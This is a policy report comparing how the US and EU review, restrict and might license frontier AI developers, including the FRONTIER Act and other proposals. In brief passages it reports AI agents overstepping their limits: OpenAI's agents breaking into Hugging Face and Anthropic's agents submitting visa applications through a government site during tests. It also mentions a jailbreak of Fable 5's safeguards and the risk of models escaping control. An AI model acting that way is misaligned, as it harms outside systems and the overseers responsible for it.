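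The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that a voluntary review will miss risks if a major developer declines to take part or if 30 days is too short to find them. It also warns that collecting sensitive details about models in federal systems could attract hackers.

### The unpublished framework

The White House said on August 3 that it had completed the framework on time. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). The order classifies the tests but not the framework, though a White House official told Axios that this did not mean the administration would "broadcast" the framework to everyone.

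Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that officials went through the document with selected companies the next day but did not let them scan or photograph it, so the companies have had to rely largely on memory. Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) said the companies at the meeting agreed to the arrangement. The framework was still unpublished in mid-October, when Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) listed what outsiders did not know about it.

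Public knowledge of the framework comes from anonymous sources. The Axios article *Scoop: Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026) cites them as saying that it covers models with closed source code, state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but does not clearly define the last two. One source later told Axios that the definition amounted to the government telling companies "you know what I mean". The framework excludes open models, which anyone can download. Officials from several agencies would review the covered models. During the review, developers would have to keep the model in a high-security environment, limit employees' access to it and log who used it.

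Companies outside the meetings cannot tell whether the framework covers them or how to prepare for a review. For this reason, Stan (2026) argues in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that secrecy favours the largest developers. A coalition of groups from the left and right has asked the White House to publish the framework. Nevada keeps its casino investigators' files closed, but prospective licence applicants can read the statute and the fee schedule.

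The public also now learns less about test results. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), an office in the Commerce Department, evaluates models that developers submit voluntarily. Days after Trump signed the order, the administration reportedly told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments, according to *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026).

### The export restriction on Anthropic

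The Commerce Department restricted foreign access to Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on June 12, ten days after the order. Both models stayed offline worldwide until the department lifted the restriction on June 30.

The government does not seem to have tested the models systematically before it acted. In *Check Before Launch*, a memo for the centre-left think tank Third Way, Sexton (2026) says that another company found a jailbreak, a way around Fable 5's safeguards, and alerted officials who had not taken part in earlier safety evaluations. Sexton cites a Wall Street Journal report that traced the restriction to talks between Amazon's chief executive and US officials.

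The administration did not explain why it lifted the restriction or what had made the models safe enough. Anthropic may have learned more in private, but its customers had no official account of what had gone wrong or whether it could happen again.

Under the export regulations, a company can generally appeal to a senior official in the Commerce Department, which made the decision. Going to court is harder, because Congress exempted export controls from the judicial review provisions of the Administrative Procedure Act. Anthropic might still have been able to bring a constitutional claim like the one Ralls won against CFIUS, but its models were back before a court would likely have ruled.

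### Whether this amounts to licensing

On June 26, two weeks after the restriction on Anthropic, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to only a small group of partners. The company said the government had requested this, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, called it "bad news". On July 8, Axios reported that the administration had allowed OpenAI to release the model broadly.

Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) argues that these events amount to licensing because the administration sets the standards, helps choose who gets early access and tells companies when they may release a model. The liberal think tank accepts that no single step created a licensing regime and that the restriction on Anthropic may have been legitimate. But it argues that every other developer now knows the possible consequences of refusing a request.

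The timing is only circumstantial evidence that OpenAI complied out of fear. OpenAI had already been discussing its plans with the government, and it may have wanted good relations or shared some of the officials' concerns. A later statement by Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, is better evidence. According to the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, he said the administration would probably use export controls again on a company that did not "cooperate". A review is not really voluntary if a company expects to lose its foreign customers by refusing it.

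These reviews resemble approval of individual models more than licensing of developers. The government has intervened over particular models, but no agency checks a developer's finances, managers or safety record before letting it operate. Critics mainly worry that officials are nonetheless judging companies by their political standing, without the published criteria and hearings that an applicant for a casino licence gets.

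### What the critics object to

Sexton makes this complaint most directly. He says that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had capabilities similar to Fable 5's but faced no such restriction, and asks whether the administration was punishing Anthropic after its dispute with the Pentagon. The Center for American Progress notes that the Pentagon has been trying since February to label Anthropic a "supply chain risk". But Sexton bases the comparison on an article about which model is better at coding, which is weak evidence that the two were equally dangerous. The government's test results, if they exist, might settle the question.

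The Cato Institute objects that the executive can take a model off the market without publishing reasons, meeting fixed criteria or facing an appeal. The last point is slightly overstated, since a company can appeal within the Commerce Department. Cato argues more broadly that a company can hardly challenge a decision in court without knowing the reasons for it. It fears that a president could use a vague claim of danger to punish a developer whose model gives answers he dislikes.

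The selection of trusted partners raises a similar problem. About 100 organisations have early access to restricted models, according to De Mooy, but the government has published no criteria for choosing them. The Center for American Progress points out that an administration could secretly give its own party access before an election and refuse the other party, though it cites no case of this.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, with no outsider to catch mistakes. It proposes that federally funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, assess the evaluations before the agencies decide. These centres already have secure facilities and do not depend on developers for money. Many depend on the Pentagon, however, so they would be less independent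 of the NSA than of developers such as OpenAI. The Federation also wants the National Institute of Standards and Technology to publish criteria for trusted partners.

These groups agree that the current process is too secret but disagree about how much power the government should have. Third Way wants a mandatory review that can stop a release. The Center for American Progress wants Congress to allow temporary restrictions, subject to disclosure and judicial review. Cato wants Congress to limit what the executive branch can do. A bill introduced in November would make the NSA's review mandatory, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*.

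### The government's case

The administration argues that compulsory regulation would slow American developers while foreign rivals caught up. Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, has said that not being first would increase the risks from adversaries (Townhall's *President Trump Names Jay Clayton As AI Czar*, 2026). He also thinks existing laws on consumer protection and product liability can deal with much of the harm. He compares AI with early aviation, when, he says, the government promoted both the industry and its safety (Asianet Newsable's *Trump Names Jay Clayton AI Czar, Head Of 'Super Intelligence Force'*). American law has long required government certification of new aircraft designs, so the analogy doesn't clearly favour a voluntary system.

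He also argues that dialogue with companies should be "candid and comprehensive", so that officials stay informed without holding developers back, according to MeriTalk (2026). Bank regulators defend secrecy with much the same argument about candour. A developer that expects its test results to become public, or to lead to a refusal, has less reason to show the government an unfinished model.

There are good reasons to classify the tests, but not the whole framework. Published tests would show foreign governments which hacking methods the NSA considers most dangerous, and developers could train their models to pass them. But the framework also covers matters such as confidentiality and who may use the models, and the government has already shown it to competing companies. De Mooy notes that export rules have long included public technical thresholds, such as the length of encryption keys,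 while officials kept their assessment methods secret. A threshold for hacking ability would be harder to express as a number, but the government could still describe the kinds of ability that lead to a review.

### The Super Intelligence Force

On October 4 Trump created the Super Intelligence Force, a group of senior officials who coordinate federal AI policy. Clayton chairs it. The other leaders are Michael, Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), and Scott Kupor, who runs the federal personnel office. Their tasks include reviewing how agencies learn of hacks, jailbreaks and other AI failures, and recommending what role the government should have in overseeing AI.

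The group adopted its charter on October 15, which started a 120-day period for its work, according to Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*. Its recommendations are therefore due around February 12, 2027, and it appears to have announced none by early December. It has asked the President's science advisers for a report on cybersecurity, biological risks and "model control and accountability". The group did not discuss new laws or rules at its first meeting.

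Michael is building a system for developers to report incidents to the government. Clayton has said the group is considering making reports compulsory, citing a recent case in which Anthropic's AI agents submitted 20 incomplete visa applications through the State Department's website during tests between May and August. Clayton said the government told Anthropic to help the affected organisations fix their systems. The public framework for such reports remains undecided. Axios' sources said in September that the unpublished framework had no process for reporting incidents publicly.

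The group also oversees the White House accord, a set of voluntary commitments that chief executives of AI companies signed in September. On December 3, six of those companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of the year and to have minimum internal controls by January 31, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026).

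Some of the people who negotiate these commitments can also investigate the companies. The FTC, which Ferguson chairs, is reportedly investigating OpenAI because OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a website that hosts AI models, in July. OpenAI may therefore find it hard to refuse a voluntary request from a group that Ferguson helps lead. The Justice Department also set up a task force in the autumn to coordinate AI cases and work with Clayton's group, according to National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ's New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026).

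Congress may learn more before the public does. Democrats won both houses in November, and incoming committee chairs have promised to investigate AI companies and the White House's ties to the industry (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026).

### How the European Union investigates a developer

The EU's AI Act applies to any company that offers a general-purpose AI model in the EU, including American developers. The Act sets duties and lets the European Commission act against companies that break them, but companies don't need the Commission's permission to release a model. Providers must keep technical documentation for their models, except for free and open-source models that don't pose what the Act calls systemic risk. Providers of models that do pose systemic risk must also test them, reduce the risks, protect the models against theft and report serious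 incidents to the AI Office, a part of the Commission.

A developer can work out in advance whether these extra duties are likely to apply. The Act presumes they apply if training the model took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (basic computer calculations). The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching this threshold or learning that it will, and can argue that its model is not dangerous despite its size. De Mooy warns that computing power is only a rough screen, because more efficient methods can produce a dangerous model below the threshold. The Commission can also apply the duties to a smaller model that it judges equally capable.

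These duties began in August 2025, and the powers to enforce them began on August 2, 2026. For models that were on sale before August 2025, providers have until August 2027 to comply with them.

An investigation normally starts with documents. The Commission can demand the provider's technical file and any other information it needs to check compliance, though the AI Office may first hold a "structured dialogue" with the company. A panel of independent scientists can also prompt an investigation by formally alerting the AI Office to a risk.

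If the documents are not enough, or if the AI Office suspects a systemic risk, it can test the model itself. It must first consult the AI Board, which represents the member states. The Commission can demand access to the model, including its source code, and appoint outside experts to do the testing.

The Commission can then tell the provider to comply with its duties, to reduce a risk if testing has raised a serious and substantiated concern, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. If the provider offers to fix the problem, the Commission can make that offer binding and close the case. It can fine a provider that breaks the rules or obstructs an investigation up to three per cent of its worldwide annual revenue, or €15 million if that is more.

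### Safeguards for the developer

The AI Office is part of the European Commission, so one institution both investigates and decides. This arrangement most closely resembles that of the Massachusetts Gaming Commission, whose own Bureau vets casino applicants. In Britain, most formal decisions at the Financial Conduct Authority must involve at least one decision-maker who did not establish the evidence. The AI Act has no such rule, and the scientists and member states only advise.

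The Act relies on procedure instead. A demand for information must state its legal basis and purpose. Before the Commission fines a provider, it must send its preliminary findings and hear the provider's reply. Other measures follow a rule from EU product law, which requires the authorities to give the exact grounds and tell the company how to appeal. They must also normally allow at least ten working days for a response, though they can act first in an emergency.

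The provider can then challenge a decision in the EU's courts, which can annul it and cancel, reduce or increase a fine. Judges may still defer to the Commission on technical questions, such as how likely a model is to help with a cyberattack.

As of early December 2026, the Commission does not appear to have published a formal decision against a provider under these powers. Four months is a short time for such a case, so this is little evidence of leniency, but it means nobody has seen how the safeguards work in practice.

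### What Article 78 keeps confidential

Article 78 of the AI Act requires everyone involved in applying the law to protect the information they obtain. This protection covers trade secrets, source code, continuing investigations, court proceedings and national security. Authorities may request only the data they strictly need, and they must secure it against hackers and delete it once they no longer need it. Deletion protects companies, but it could leave a later reviewer without the evidence, as could the American bank regulators' plan to keep fewer copies.

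The duty of confidentiality does not stop authorities from sharing information with one another or issuing warnings. Article 78 also refers to exceptions in EU trade secrets law, which protect journalism and people who reveal wrongdoing in the public interest. Anyone may ask the Commission for its documents under separate rules, but it can refuse in order to protect commercial interests or an investigation, unless a stronger public interest favours disclosure.

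The Commission must publish a list of the models that pose systemic risk, leaving out confidential information. The AI Act does not say that the Commission must publish its decisions against providers. The Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, does require this for the Commission's main enforcement decisions.

### Comparing the two regimes

| | American framework | American export restriction | EU AI Act |
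|---|---|---|---|
| Who examines the model | Several agencies | Apparently nobody, beyond a company's report of a jailbreak | The AI Office or outside experts |
| Who decides | The NSA director, on whether a model is covered | The Commerce Department | The Commission |
| Can it stop a release? | No | Yes, in effect | Yes |
| Reasons for the developer | "As appropriate" | None made public | Required |
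| Appeal | No enforceable right | Mainly within the department | EU courts |

Neither the United States nor the EU gives the decision to a body separate from the investigators. The United States involves more agencies, but this spreads responsibility without creating an independent check. If a review goes wrong, the NSA and the officials it consulted can blame each other. In the EU, the Commission is clearly responsible, and a court can make it defend its reasoning.

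The EU's advantage on publicity is smaller. Its rules are public, but the developer may be the only outsider who sees the Commission's reasons. Incident reports also go only to the authorities. In both the EU and the United States, a company may therefore be the first to describe a case publicly, as MGM was in New Jersey. This has already happened in the United States, where OpenAI announced the government's request to limit GPT-5.6 and Anthropic published its own statement about the export restriction on the day it took effect.

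American agencies can publish a conclusion without the evidence behind it. On December 2, the NSA and two other offices announced that AI companies had made discoveries that weakened some current encryption. They said the discoveries did not pose an immediate and widespread threat, but did not name the affected systems, according to The Paypers' *ONCD, NSA, and CISA flag SI risks to cryptography* (2026). The agencies thus warned banks to upgrade quickly while revealing little to criminals about where to attack. But they had made the assessment with the companies concerned, and no outsider could check it.

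## Proposals to license or audit frontier AI developers

The American reviews of 2026 are based on an executive order and export rules. Several members of Congress and at least one developer, Anthropic, want a statute instead. Their proposals differ on who should examine a developer and who could stop it. The most detailed bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), would license the examiners but not the developers.

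### Proposals from 2023 and 2024

*Frontier AI Regulation*, a July 2023 paper by Markus Anderljung and colleagues, listed licences among the ways a government could enforce safety standards for the most capable models. That September, Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley published a short framework for an independent body that would license companies developing advanced general-purpose models. The body could audit applicants and would have strict conflict-of-interest rules for its staff. Congress never enacted the framework.

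Cole Salvador's *Certified Safe* (2024) drew on how the Federal Aviation Administration certifies aircraft. A developer would need a regulator's approval for the model, rather than a licence for the company, before a very large training run and again before release.

### Who has to register under the FRONTIER Act

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act on July 23, 2026. It came from a 269-page draft that they divided so each part could go to the committee responsible for its subject, as Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*.

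The bill covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the European Union's threshold. A "large" developer is one that has taken in more than $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI over the previous three years. For a "very large" developer, the figures are $5 billion and $10 billion.

The bill would require large developers to publish a safety framework, follow it, and hire an outside auditor every year to check that they do. They would also have to register by filing a disclosure statement with the Commerce Department and paying a fee, and could not legally develop or operate a frontier model without doing so. Registration resembles a licence, except that the bill gives officials no grounds for turning away a company that files a truthful statement.

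Casino regulators commonly vet shareholders who own more than five per cent of an applicant. The bill uses nearly the same threshold for privately held developers, which must name everyone who owns at least five per cent of the company or has done so in the past five years. But the bill does not require anyone to investigate these owners. Publicly traded developers must name only owners of 50 per cent or more, so most would name nobody. The department must publish a list of registered developers, but it is unclear whether the list would include their owners.

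### Licensing the investigators

A very large developer would also have to hire an independent verification organisation (IVO), a private assessor licensed by a new Commerce Department official, the Under Secretary for AI Security. The annual auditor would check whether the developer followed its own framework, while the IVO would judge whether the framework and the developer's practices are good enough.

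The bill's standard is met if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. The bill defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident involving, for example, a biological weapon or a cyberattack. An IVO might therefore have to weigh faster medical research against a small chance of a mass killing, and two competent assessors could easily reach opposite conclusions.

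To get a licence, an IVO must show that it is independent of the AI industry and submit a plan describing its testing methods, the qualifications of its staff and how it will keep up with new technology. It qualifies only if the Under Secretary, who can consult panels of experts, finds every part of the plan adequate.

The Under Secretary must revoke an IVO's licence if the IVO loses its independence, its plan proves misleading or its methods become obsolete. The Under Secretary must also revoke the licence if a model that the IVO verified turns out to fall short of the standard, unless the IVO had reported the problem and the developer ignored its advice. This exception gives IVOs a strong reason to report their doubts, though some may report trivial ones to protect themselves. The rules act as something like a suitability check on IVOs, which the bill does not apply to developers.

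### From assessment to remedy

At least every six months, an IVO sends a report to the Under Secretary and the developer at the same time, so the developer cannot use an advance copy to press for softer wording. Crown, by contrast, could comment on drafts of its Australian regulator's reviews.

The developer then has 14 days to describe what it will do about any problems, and the IVO has seven days to give an opinion on whether that is enough. If new information overturns an earlier conclusion, the IVO must send a supplementary report within seven days. The bill requires the Under Secretary to write rules on when corrective action is mandatory, but it doesn't itself require a developer to carry out the recommendations.

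The developer must give the IVO access to the records, staff and systems it reasonably needs, and the IVO must describe in its report any significant limits on that access. The bill does not mention lawyer-client privilege, and a court would probably not read a general duty to give access as overriding it. A developer could then withhold its lawyers' warnings, as Crown did. The bill also lacks Nevada's rule that documents stay privileged after a company hands them over, so lawyers may advise against sharing them voluntarily.

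### Emergency orders

Only the Secretary of Commerce can stop a model. An IVO that finds an imminent catastrophic risk must refer it to the Secretary within 72 hours. The Secretary can then suspend or restrict the model's development, its release or the company's own use of it. The Secretary must consult the Under Secretary but does not need the Under Secretary's agreement.

The Secretary begins with a provisional order based on a preliminary judgment. Before issuing it, the Secretary gives the developer notice and a chance to fix the problem, unless the danger is too urgent. The developer then has ten days to request a hearing, and the Secretary has 30 days from the request to hold one and rule. A provisional order lapses after 45 days at most. To keep the restriction in place, the Secretary must issue a final order with written findings. A final order lasts 90 days, and the Secretary can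 renew it after making new findings. A company that breaks an order faces a penalty of up to $10 million a day, and people who wilfully break one can go to prison for up to ten years.

At the hearing, the Secretary must show that adequate evidence supports the order and must give the developer all the information behind it. The bill makes no exception for classified evidence. Ralls, a company that challenged a CFIUS decision, won access only to the unclassified evidence. The bill's rule is much fairer to the developer, but a Secretary might hesitate to act, or might leave out the best evidence, to protect a secret source.

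The Secretary would rule on a challenge to the Secretary's own order. *Withrow* suggests this is constitutional. But because the bill doesn't require a decision on the record, the federal rule on separation of functions would probably not apply. Officials who had prepared the case could then privately advise the Secretary on the ruling.

Under the bill, a court can hear only constitutional challenges to the law or the Secretary's authority while a provisional order is in force. Once there is a final order, a federal district court in Washington can set it aside if it is arbitrary or otherwise unlawful. If the Secretary let a provisional order lapse, it seems no court would ever examine the evidence for it. Anthropic's models were offline for 19 days in June. The bill would allow a company to lose a model for more than twice that long before a judge considered whether the danger was real.

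The bill would also make these orders the only way for any federal official, including the President, to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. A developer could sue over a restriction imposed in another way. This provision might not have prevented June's export restriction, since officials could have cited a different reason, such as foreign access to sensitive technology.

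### What the FRONTIER Act would keep confidential

The developer must publish each regular assessment within 30 days, with redactions and a summary. The developer writes the summary, as drug companies wrote their own accounts of FDA refusals, but readers could check it against the assessment. Redactions can protect trade secrets, security measures, personal privacy, public safety and national security. The published version must describe what was redacted and justify it.

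If the Under Secretary or an attorney general thinks a redaction removes too much, the Under Secretary must review it within 30 days. State attorneys general can take part if they sign up to receive the reports. Journalists and researchers have no right to request a review. They also cannot get the full assessment from the Commerce Department, because the bill exempts the assessment from the Freedom of Information Act.

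The duty to publish does not cover the developer's response, the IVO's opinion of that response or any supplementary report. The public could learn in March that a developer had protected its models poorly, but not find out whether it had fixed the problem until the next assessment in September. Bank examiners' findings stay secret because publishing them could start a run on the bank. That reason does not apply here, although describing an unrepaired weakness could help someone steal the models.

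The Secretary must publish final emergency orders, subject to redaction. Provisional orders go to congressional committees within three days, but the bill does not require the Secretary to publish them. Customers would notice if a popular model disappeared, and the developer would probably give the first public explanation, as Anthropic did in June.

### Jayapal's charters

A framework that Representative Pramila Jayapal released on October 1 comes closer to licensing developers. Companies worth $1 billion or more would need approval from Congress to operate, and smaller companies would need it from a new National AI Charter Authority, according to Broadband Breakfast. Each charter would need new approval every ten years. Charter fees would fund the Authority, and a bipartisan council of state attorneys general would advise it.

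High-risk systems would also have to pass tests in isolated government facilities before release, and federal inspectors could order a company to shut a system down. A chartered company could own AI systems or the infrastructure they run on, but not both.

A vote in Congress would be very public, but the largest developers could lobby the politicians deciding whether to let them operate. In the early nineteenth century, American state legislatures created many corporations by passing a separate act for each one. States later replaced most of these acts with general rules for incorporation, partly because favours and bribes had influenced who got a charter. A company that Congress rejected might also have no written findings to challenge.

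Jayapal has not yet turned her framework into a bill. The framework does not define "AI company", so it is hard to tell which businesses would need a charter.

### Anthropic's draft and other alternatives

Anthropic has privately shared a draft bill with members of Congress. Under the bill, outside evaluators registered with the Commerce Department would regularly review each large developer and its models, and would have to report certain imminent risks to the department within 72 hours. According to Baker Botts, the department could halt a model only by persuading a federal judge in Washington. The danger would have to be near-term and foreseeable, and come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. The bill's thresholds for deaths, injuries and damage match those in the FRONTIER Act.

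Under the FRONTIER Act, the government can act first and the developer has to wait for a court, while under Anthropic's draft bill the model stays available until a judge rules. Judges can issue temporary orders within hours, but they might struggle to assess a technical danger that quickly. Anthropic has a stake in whether a judge must rule first, since the Commerce Department restricted two of its models without going to a judge.

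In September, Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar were negotiating a third proposal, a bill that would require developers to design their products to prevent catastrophic risks. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) relayed a Reuters report that the government could stop the release of certain models, and that a company could challenge the decision in federal court. The negotiators disagreed about who should run the safety tests and had not published the bill's text.

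Representative Josh Gottheimer's bill, introduced in November, would require developers to take part in the National Security Agency's review under Executive Order 14409, which is now voluntary. That requirement would not by itself give anyone the power to stop a release. If the rest of the order's arrangements stayed in place, the agency's director would still both set the standard and apply it.

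Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has proposed an industry standards body. American stockbrokers' fees support a comparable body, the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority. It examines brokers and can expel them, and they can appeal to the Securities and Exchange Commission and then to a court. An AI body funded the same way could afford to hire experts away from the developers. Without a public agency above it, though, a few large companies might write the rules for their smaller rivals.

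The table compares four proposals that would let the government or a court stop a model. Their terms are the best known of any such proposals. A dash marks a point that the published summaries do not specify.

| | FRONTIER Act | Jayapal's framework | Anthropic's draft | Senate draft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who investigates | Licensed assessors | The Charter Authority, at least for testing | Registered evaluators | In dispute |
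| Who pays | The developer | Developers, through charter fees | – | – |
| Who decides | The Secretary of Commerce, in an emergency | Congress or the Charter Authority | A federal judge, at the Commerce Department's request | The government |
| What stays confidential | Redacted passages, the developer's response and supplementary reports | – | – | – |
| Who reviews the decision | The Secretary, then a federal court | – | Presumably a higher court | A federal court |

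### Assessors paid by the companies they assess

Critics of private assessment worry that an assessor will go easy on the company that pays it. The risk is unusually high here because an IVO would have few possible clients, and losing one could put it out of business. The FRONTIER Act lets the developer choose its IVO and does not itself prevent the developer from replacing one that finds too many problems.

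Experimental evidence suggests that who pays auditors affects how truthfully they report. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues studied pollution audits of factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. Normally, each factory chose and paid its own auditor, and auditors often reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figure was higher. For a randomly selected group of factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had some of their readings checked. Those auditors reported more truthfully, and the factories then polluted less. Measuring smoke is much easier than judging the risk from an AI model, so spot checks might work less well on an IVO.

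The FRONTIER Act protects the independence of the annual audit better than that of the IVO's work. It forbids an auditor and a developer to have a financial interest in each other, and it bans payments that depend on the audit's results. For IVOs, it leaves the rules on conflicts and funding to the Under Secretary. Those rules could require developers to pay into a common fund and let the department assign the assessors. Nevada's casino applicants already pay for investigators they do not choose. But a developer might object that the bill requires it to "retain" an IVO, which implies a choice.

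Supporters of the bill can point to other checks. The Under Secretary could order an extra assessment at any time to test an IVO's findings, much as the researchers in Gujarat did. The Comptroller General, who heads Congress's audit agency, would report every year on whether IVOs were independent of the industry.

But the bill also shields a licensed IVO from lawsuits over catastrophes involving the models it assessed, except for wilful misconduct that causes death or serious injury. Some protection makes sense, because few organisations would take the job if one disaster could bankrupt them. Under this bill, though, a careless assessor would have little to fear beyond losing its licence.

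### Scarce experts and protected incumbents

Few people outside the developers know how to test a frontier model, and many of those who do have worked for a developer. IVOs would have trouble finding staff if the Under Secretary interpreted independence strictly, while a loose interpretation would let people assess their former colleagues. The bill allows an IVO to subcontract part of the work to specialists, who must meet the same standards. Government testing would face the same shortage, since agencies recruit from the same small group and usually pay less.

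A shortage of IVOs could also delay the whole system. Very large developers do not have to hire an IVO until a year after the Under Secretary has licensed one with the capacity to take on a client. If none qualified for a licence, the requirement would never take effect.

Costly regulation can also keep out new competitors, as Cabot warns. The FRONTIER Act deals with this by reserving its most expensive duties for very large developers, defined as those that exceed both a revenue threshold and a spending threshold. A company that spent $20 billion on research but sold almost nothing would therefore not have to hire an IVO, however dangerous the models in its laboratory were. The Under Secretary can raise the thresholds but not lower them.

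Anthropic's June policy framework, on which its draft is based, would cover a developer of very large models if it earned more than $500 million a year from AI or spent more than $1 billion a year on AI research. These thresholds would cover the company in the example. They would also impose costs on some start-ups before they had any customers.

### Vetting executives

The FRONTIER Act contains no test of executives' honesty, debts or associates like those casino regulators use to try to keep dishonest people out, and the published summaries of Jayapal's framework and Anthropic's draft don't mention one. Jayapal would instead make executives certify every quarter that their company was safe and complying with the law, with perjury charges to punish those who lied. She would also require an independent chief safety officer and a board that included a technical safety specialist.

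One argument for vetting is that the FRONTIER Act depends heavily on developers telling the truth. They would have to report serious safety incidents within 72 hours and normally send the government a quarterly summary of the risks from models they used internally. An IVO could miss an incident that managers had agreed to hide, as the Massachusetts investigators missed the Wynn settlement. If executives had previously misled a regulator, that would be a good reason to distrust their reports even if their models did well in tests.

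However, a general test of good character would risk the arbitrary refusals that Cabot warns of, and removing the founder of one of the few leading developers would greatly affect the market. Congress could limit the test to specific conduct, such as fraud, lying to regulators or punishing employees who reported a hazard.

### Due process for licence applicants

If Congress licensed developers, companies would challenge refusals and revocations in court. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) examines how judges might respond. Mark and Scher work for organisations concerned with the dangers of advanced AI and favour requiring approval for models. They argue that Congress would have to pass a new law to require approval, because courts are now sceptical of agencies that claim broad powers under old laws.

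Due process protects interests that a company already has, so a developer that is selling models would have a stronger claim than a new applicant, as the Ralls and Caesars cases suggest. In *Board of Regents v. Roth* (1972), a state university declined to renew a professor's one-year contract without giving a reason. The Supreme Court held that he was not entitled to a hearing, because his contract had not promised him a job beyond that year.

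Mark and Scher advise Congress to specify when a developer's entitlement begins. They would start certification while a model is still being planned, before the company has spent much money on it, and would let licences expire unless the holder renewed them in time. These measures would make the law easier to defend but would also give the regulator more leverage, since a company that needs a renewal soon has a reason to avoid disputes. The Administrative Procedure Act reduces that leverage a little by keeping a licence for a continuing activity valid until the agency decides, provided the company applied for renewal on time.

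A company is in a stronger position once it has a licence. In *Bell v. Burson* (1971), Georgia planned to suspend an uninsured driver's licence after an accident unless he put up money to cover the damage, without considering whether he was at fault. The Supreme Court held that the state first had to give him a hearing on whether there was a reasonable possibility that he was liable. Mark and Scher infer that a regulator may have to give a developer a hearing before ending its licence.

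Courts decide how thorough the hearing must be by applying the balancing test in *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976). They consider what the company would lose, how likely the procedure is to produce a mistake, and how much another safeguard would help. They weigh these against the government's interest and the burden of the extra safeguard. The first two factors favour a careful hearing, because a developer could lose a great deal of revenue and experts often disagree about what a test result means.

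An emergency can justify acting before a hearing. The Supreme Court has allowed officials to seize diseased food this way, though the owner could still sue afterwards. Mark and Scher expect judges to accept an immediate halt if the government has evidence of imminent danger. The FRONTIER Act's quick hearing would help the government defend a provisional order, but the lack of ordinary court review until a final order would be harder to justify.

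A developer might also claim that the regulator had singled it out, as Caesars did. Mark and Scher think such a claim is very unlikely to succeed, but they advise regulators to apply clear standards and document the evidence against any company they refuse more often than others. Both practices would also help outsiders judge complaints of political favouritism.

Free speech objections could be a greater obstacle to these proposals than due process objections. Mark and Scher think that the First Amendment probably protects a model's algorithms but not its weights, and that courts would probably allow an approval system with adequate procedural safeguards. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the Supreme Court required film censors to go to court promptly to justify a ban. If judges applied that rule to AI models, Anthropic's draft would satisfy it more easily than the FRONTIER Act, because the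 draft makes the government ask a court first.

### State rules and prospects in Congress

The FRONTIER Act as introduced would bar states from imposing new obligations on developers for catastrophic risk disclosure, outside auditing or incident reporting. The wording on auditing is hard to follow, but it appears to rule out a state licence aimed at catastrophic risk. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports that at a conference on December 1, the head of a technology trade group argued for a consistent national standard, while a Utah legislator said states had stepped in because Congress had failed to act.

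Trahan is rewriting the bill. On November 19 she released an outline that would let states keep stricter laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026), so a state licence might still be allowed. Politico reported that her version would also require audits of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build their successors with little human involvement. Lau and colleagues reported that, as of December 1, Obernolte had not agreed to the changes and Trahan might go ahead without him.

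The House referred the original bill to two committees in July, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026). By mid-November the bill had 11 co-sponsors from both parties, as Crowell & Moring noted. Obernolte had hoped for a hearing that month and a vote in December. The current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, and sponsors will have to reintroduce any bill it has not passed by then. Democrats will hold 56 seats in the new Senate, short of the 60 votes most bills need, and President Trump could veto anything that passes.

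## What to disclose about the vetting of a frontier AI developer

A statute licensing frontier AI developers would have to specify which findings the authority publishes and when. The proposals before Congress include little about findings on a developer's owners or managers, because most would not require vetting of either group. The older licensing regimes and three state laws on frontier AI are the best available guides.

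### The cases compared

| Regime | Who investigates and decides | Reasons published | File published | Outside check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nevada casinos | A board investigates, a commission decides | In writing for refusals only | No | Public meetings |
| New Jersey casinos | A division investigates, a commission decides first licences | After hearings on first licences | Rarely | State courts |
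| Massachusetts casinos | A bureau inside the commission investigates, the commissioners decide | Yes | Redacted reports in major cases | State courts, for licence holders |
| Victoria's casino in 2018 | One regulator | Yes | No | A royal commission, three years later |
| Clearances for contractors' staff | Separate offices | In contested cases, without names | No | Courts, rarely |
| CFIUS | A committee investigates, the President can prohibit | Rarely | No | Courts, on procedure |
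| New drugs in the US | Reviewers and senior officials in one agency | For approvals, and for refusals since 2025 with pauses | Reviews, after approval | Expert committees, for some drugs |
| American banks | One supervisor | For formal orders only | No, except after a failure | An inspector general, after a costly failure |
| British financial firms | One authority, with a decision-maker from outside the investigation | Usually | No | A tribunal |
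| US reviews of AI models | Several agencies, with the NSA director deciding | No | No | None |
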